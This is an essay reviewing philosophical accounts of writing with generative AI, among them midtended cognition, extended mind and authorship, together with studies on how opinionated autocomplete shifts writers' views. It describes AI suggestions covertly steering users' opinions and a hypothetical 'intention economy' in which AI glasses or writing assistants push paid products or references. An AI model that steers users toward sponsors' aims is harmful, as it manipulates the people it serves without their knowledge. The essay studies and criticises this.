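A defender of the extended mind can reply that the theory never required tools to be passive. Andy Clark sees generative AI as another opportunity for people to build hybrid thinking systems. In 1998, he and Chalmers allowed that other people might be part of someone's mind. They thought that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A spouse isn't passive, but the spouse here mainly remembers things, so the example doesn't explain what happens when a part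 of the extended mind starts finishing sentences.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, applied the idea of cognitive extension to AI that is not autonomous. More recently, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, argue that autonomous systems can extend cognition too, and that an extension need not improve the user's abilities. They use a multidimensional account and distinguish constitutive, complementary and substitutive relations between person and system. If this account works, a richer version of the existing theory is enough to cover active contributions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo have in a way begun to enrich the theory themselves by adapting depth and width from Heersmink's dimensions.

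Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, also reject both the tool and the social partner as models for AI, but they conclude that AI should count as part of the user's own cognition. This makes it harder to express that a suggested word is distinctive because it comes from outside the user and may serve someone else's ends.

The best reason for a separate term may be timescale. In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, Zhao (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system becomes part of a person's cognitive architecture. The person and system must adapt to each other for at least six months, the system must perform the mental function about as well as the person does, and it must be causally involved in what the person does. A spell-checker does not meet all three criteria, and neither does the colleague who offers "abstruse" or any program on its first day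 of use. Yet these can all take part in midtension, which concerns the making of one particular thing. Theorists of extended cognition also discuss brief cases, such as turning a Tetris shape on the screen, but much of the recent discussion of AI is about lasting ones.

### Part of the writing, or an influence on it?

Most of these accounts hold that AI can be part of a person's thinking, and critics of the extended mind have long asked how anyone could tell. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa describe a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something belongs to a mind because it interacts closely with one. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, insists that AI can be part of cognition itself, not just an outside influence on it. The distinction is clear enough in the abstract, but it gives no way to decide which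 of the two a particular suggestion is.

One possible test is to take the technology away. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* quotes the Yale psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who thinks the answer could depend on what happens then. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite research showing that habitual users of satellite navigation become disoriented without it. But the test shows what people depend on, which includes many things that are not part of their thinking, such as the coffee a writer may need to write well.

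Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, applies a stricter test, mutual manipulability, to the question of when AI is part of cognition. Philosophers of science use this test to identify the parts of a mechanism. Something is a part if changing it changes the whole activity and changing the activity changes it. Coffee fails because it stays the same when the writer switches topic from canals to railways. A phrase suggested by the AI passes because a different phrase would have changed the sentence, and a different opening would have changed the phrase. But an editor who comments on each chapter as it arrives also passes, though most people would say that the editor merely influenced the book. The test identifies the parts of a joint process but doesn't determine whose process it is.

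Zhao proposes a measurement. Let H be the state of the person at time t and A the state of the AI system. Their mutual adaptation then requires

I(H; A) > τ,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one state reveals about the other, and τ is a threshold. Zhao expects mere tools to score low. Otto's notebook would presumably score high, though, since he writes everything in it. Two students who revise from the same lecture notes might score high as well, without either being part of the other's mind. A statistical link of this kind can support a claim about constitution but can't establish it.

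Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo require that the writer adopt the phrase, which helps distinguish an AI's suggestion from an editor's comment. An author who follows a comment still has to write the change, whereas an accepted phrase goes into the text as it stands. But the requirement also means that whether the phrase is part of the writer's thinking depends partly on her attitude, which can change. She might disown the phrase next week, and it would be strange if that altered what had been part of her thinking today.

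Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo may not need so strong a word. They could say that a suggestion can shape an intention that is still forming, and then remain in the finished work. That describes the missing word well, distinguishes it from coffee and most editing, and doesn't require anyone to decide where the mind ends.

### If language models are agents after all

People with quite different theories of mind can accept the argument that using generative AI differs from using a tool, but the argument that it differs from working with a person depends heavily on the enactive account of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a computational view, for example, can "comfortably" treat language models as agents. On that view, having a mind largely means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn such an inference,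 and a language model can draw it too. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view because they think an action needs a purpose of the agent's own, not just a suitable output.

If the computational view is correct, the definition of midtended cognition would still hold, since it already covers jazz musicians, as would the scales of depth and width. But writing with a language model would be a fine-grained form of collaboration with an unusual partner, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would lose their main reason for denying that it is social.

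They would also face an argument that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues make against Shaw and Nave, who treat AI as a new "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation. One of Shaw and Nave's reasons is that people adopt AI's answers without checking them. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that people defer to confident doctors in the same way. If AI differs only in scale, speed or availability, they argue, the difference is one of degree and doesn't justify positing a new cognitive system. A colleague who offers one word and a program that offers thousands might also seem to differ only in degree.

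The argument is weaker against midtension than against System 3, because Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo never claimed that midtension began with AI. They place it on a scale that has ordinary conversation at its low end, so they can accept that the difference is one of degree. Naming part of that scale can still be useful, whether the partner is a machine or a human musician.

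## What happens to authorship and autonomy?

Midtended cognition requires only that a person keep some sense of authorship over what she makes, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not think this feeling settles whose work it is. Even if a writer feels that a text is hers, and even though she is the only real agent involved, the text may not be "a completely authentic product of her agency in the traditional sense". By authenticity they mean how far the work expresses that agency. They think this matters beyond the credit for one text because, following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, they hold that people partly become who they are by telling and writing about themselves, and a system that nobody outside the company that runs it can inspect may now help with the telling, often at a scale the writer doesn't notice.

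### Feeling in control

There is some evidence that people can feel in control of a text while an AI assistant steers it. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. An inline assistant had offered them suggestions whenever they paused, and the researchers had set it to argue for one side. One participant admitted drifting from a neutral position but was untroubled, saying "I have my free will, I hope". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Many of the writers had stopped considering what they thought about social media and were instead deciding whether they agreed with the latest suggestion.

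Bhat and colleagues then analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with the same kind of assistant. In 462 sessions people wrote alone, in 423 the assistant favoured social media, and in 406 it was critical of social media. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Since the experimenters chose which assistant each person got, this is good evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote about. People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic also had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words, compared with people who saw none. These two figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began with loneliness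 would tend to see suggestions about loneliness.

The essays may still have been sincere. Most participants accepted only what they agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with. Someone who believes that social media keeps her in touch with friends and also that it wastes her evenings could honestly write either essay. But she may not have chosen which of her opinions to express, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's distinction helps to isolate that part of authorship.

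People also don't reliably remember which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence expanding on each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with the underlying ideas alone or with AI.

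| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

The question had two possible answers, so 37.7% is worse than guessing. People who had put the chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong. The test may have encouraged the mistake by showing only the sentence, since people who recognise their own sentence have some reason to think the idea was theirs too. The participants also exchanged complete ideas with the chatbot, which counts as conversation on the depth scale. Still, the result suggests that a sense of authorship can grow after the work is finished, which is awkward for journals and courts that ask people to declare,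 months later, what an AI contributed.

### Tuned to whom?

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo suggest that width, the amount of context a system draws on, can help in judging authenticity. If a system has learned from everything a writer has written, its suggestions come indirectly from her, and the result seems more authentic than one based on her last sentence alone. Earlier theorists of extended cognition made a similar point about tools that suit one user.

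But the owner of a notebook adapts it herself, whereas a company tunes an AI system. The company could tune the system to the writer but also to the company's own values and goals, and she couldn't know unless the system were open-source, explainable and audited by people she could trust. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a personal AI that learns from a person's work throughout her life but has also learned from branded content, for the benefit of an investor in the company that makes it. Because both influences would reach her in the same familiar style, the personal tuning would make the commercial tuning harder to notice. The work she produced with the AI could then be less authentic even though it felt more like her own voice.

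Models that anyone can download solve part of this problem, because the developer cannot later change a copy the user keeps. But a downloaded model can still have preferences from training that the user cannot see.

### Curators and stewards

Other philosophers define authorship by what a person does with a text, wherever the words came from. Rodrigues (2025), in *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, describes a person who writes with AI as an "epistemic curator" who takes intellectual responsibility for the result. In a 2026 article, Rodrigues develops this into the Apt Curation Model, using the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of skilled performance. For Sosa, a performance is accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it succeeds because it is skilful. If an archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back onto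 the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit by luck. On Rodrigues's model, an AI-assisted text is the human author's apt performance if it succeeds through her competence in designing it, questioning the system, checking the output and putting the parts together.

Rodrigues's standard has the advantage of not depending on how the writer feels. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting sentences without reading to the end. That person might still feel like the author and meet the definition of midtended cognition, but would clearly not be an apt curator of those sentences.

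Curation fits midtension less well in another respect. A curator usually judges something that already exists by standards she already has, while a mid-sentence suggestion can arrive before the writer knows what she wants to say. Careful checking can also show that a claim is true without showing why the system proposed that claim rather than another. A text could therefore be aptly curated and still not be authentic in Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's sense.

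Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises the model but asks for more reasons to adopt this concept of authorship over others. That seems fair, since a scientific journal mainly needs someone who has checked the claims and can answer for them, but a person who receives a love letter probably wants more from its author than apt curation.

Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which the traditional image of the solitary author hides. They also argue that an AI cannot be an author because it cannot be accountable or justify what it produces, so identifiable people must remain answerable for the result. If they are right about the history, a text is not inauthentic merely because some of it came from outside the writer. Barandiaran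 and Pérez-Verdugo's example of branded content suggests that a better test of inauthenticity is whether the writer has unknowingly served someone else's aims.

One could also ask whether the maker knows why she made the work as she did. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. In their example, a man draws a robot but lets an AI draw the arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he may be able to say only that the AI did it. He could defer to a human partner's reasons, but Zhang and Varshney think an AI has none.

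However, writers are good at finding reasons for a sentence afterwards. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then "wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it" and used a personal experience to do so. The reason may have been genuine, but it came after the sentence. So a writer's ability to explain every line doesn't show that the lines began with her, although explaining them may be how she makes some of them her own.

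### A glass of Txakoli

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's main worry is that companies will sell access to this process. They imagine a diner ordering wine to go with fish on a hot day. The diner says, "how about a fresh white wine, like ...", and a voice from a pair of AI glasses whispers "Txakoli Generative" (Txakoli is a Basque white wine). The glasses have picked up the long wine list, the conversation about the food and the diner's tastes. The diner has tried this wine before but missed it on the list. However, two other wines on the list would have suited just as well, and the producer of Txakoli Generative has paid for its promotion.

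The example closely follows the one about the missing word "abstruse", and it exposes a weakness in one of the reasons Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give for adopting a suggestion. They say a person may make a suggestion her own because she would have chosen it in better circumstances. The diner might well have chosen this wine after noticing it, but the same is true of the other two wines. Even if the suggestion is good and the diner enjoys the wine, a payment still determined the choice between options the diner had not yet compared.

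Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call a market in such suggestions an intention economy. In the attention economy, television and social media compete for people's attention and try to create desires or make it easier to act on them. In an intention economy, companies would pay to influence people's intentions as they form. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also imagine an assistant that helps scholars write papers and recommends references from universities that have bought a marketing package. They expect a move in this direction because social media companies gained users and their trust before finding ways to make money from users' behaviour.

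Some advertising in an AI assistant would work differently. A labelled advertisement beside an answer competes for attention much as one beside search results does. A paid product name inside the answer is closer to the wine example, and a paid phrase that completes the user's own sentence is closer still. A waiter may also recommend a wine because the restaurant wants to sell it, but diners know that the waiter works for the restaurant, whereas the glasses' suggestions seem to be made for the wearer's benefit.

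No experiment has tested the wine example, but several have tested whether slanted suggestions change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the social media experiment whose records Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed. It had 1,506 participants, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in their posts. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

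*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had no help, some got AI suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, people who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had no help.

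The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. This fits Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's view that a contribution has a special influence when it arrives while someone is still working out what to say. The comparison does not test that view cleanly, because participants saw the list only before writing, whereas the suggestions kept coming. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. Their shift is hard to count as midtension because they adopted none of the AI's text, so a company might not need midtension to influence what people intend.

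In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This makes it less likely that a general notice about paid suggestions would protect users, although Williams-Ceci thinks warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the suggestions. Both experiments measured short-term changes in opinion, and neither shows how long the changes last or whether suggestions would affect a purchase in the same way.

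### Skill, work and control

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also worry that people will lose creative abilities they no longer use. Cars led people to move less and then to take up sport to compensate, and calculators made people worse at arithmetic. They add that AI models can deteriorate when developers train them on AI-generated material. If people and models both became less original, there might eventually be too little new work for either to learn from.

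The evidence for a lasting loss of creative skill is thin. Zindulka and colleagues cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of their own texts than people who wrote unaided or with a search engine, and their brain recordings showed weaker engagement. These findings concern people who had help at the time. Evidence of a loss of skill would have to show that people did worse after the help was gone than if they had never had it.

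Bhat and colleagues' records suggest that people who write with an assistant might get worse at thinking of sentences themselves. These people took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a session lasting about four, and people spent part of the session judging them when they might otherwise have been thinking of their own sentences. Judging sentences is also a skill, and writers might get better at it with practice.

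Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also foresee a "generative class" of workers whose main job is to co-pilot AI systems as part of a larger production process. They expect this work to alienate people more deeply than factory labour did. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI suggestions made writers more productive but less satisfied with the process. That loss of satisfaction is much milder than the alienation Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo predict.

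Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo take seriously the opposite hope, that generative AI will give everyone the abilities of an expert, and say that people with access already get a real creative boost. They object that this help depends on a few large companies, because hardly anyone else can afford the resources the systems need. Public libraries and schools also spread knowledge widely, but citizens have some say in how they are run. Users of a commercial AI system may gain a great deal of ability while having almost no control over the system.

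### AI between people

Most of these examples involve one person and one system, but people often write to each other. An AI that helps someone answer an email can make the reply politer, quicker or more conventional, or pass over something the other person said. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that, across many messages, such changes could affect the norms by which people deal with one another. AI could also take on some of the work of family therapists, secretaries and lawyers. It might make coordination smoother but plans less stable. They compare this possible effect on plans to that of instant messaging, which turned fixed arrangements, such as meeting friends every Wednesday, into constant negotiation.

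Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also see promise for democracy in this ability to mediate. Barandiaran has co-written a book about Decidim, a digital platform for participatory democracy. The two cite experiments in which AI helps to run public deliberation. The system summarises many people's contributions and rewrites citizens' proposals, which participants then change and choose between. It can also connect the proposals with expert advice as they are developed into public policy. A resident who knows what is wrong with a bus route but has never written a policy proposal could benefit, as could a council with thousands of comments to read. They hope that such systems could also uncover hidden disagreements, expose people to views outside their usual circles and help them reach consensus.

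Letting participants change and reject the AI's proposals is an important safeguard, but the social media experiment suggests it isn't enough. Writers in that experiment could reject any suggestion but could not tell which topics the assistant had left out. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers offer several alternatives and place suggestions that might change a writer's direction somewhere away from the cursor, such as in a sidebar. A public platform could similarly publish several competing summaries along with the original comments. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would also want the system to be open and participatory.

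### Writing against the suggestion

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also see a benefit in refusing what the AI offers. They borrow from the writer Douglas Rushkoff the idea that people can push against a generated suggestion, and compare this to a surfer who takes speed from a wave and then turns across it. If authenticity means being open to change, and not just repeating one's past, a system that predicts the obvious next step could help people become more authentic by showing them what to avoid.

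Some of Bhat and colleagues' participants did something like this without being asked. One, whose assistant was much more positive about social media than they were, felt prompted to argue with its suggestions. Another, a trained writer, typed quickly so that no suggestions would appear. Arguing with the suggestions produced arguments that the first participant might not otherwise have made, but the suggestions still set the topic. To create against a suggestion in Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's sense, a writer may have to reject the question it raises as well as the answer it gives.

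Personal tuning could also help a poet break her habits. A system that has learned them could show her the line she would normally write next, and she could then write a different one. This would work only if the predictions reflected only her own habits. If a sponsor had also shaped them, she could not tell whether she was breaking a habit or turning down an advertisement.
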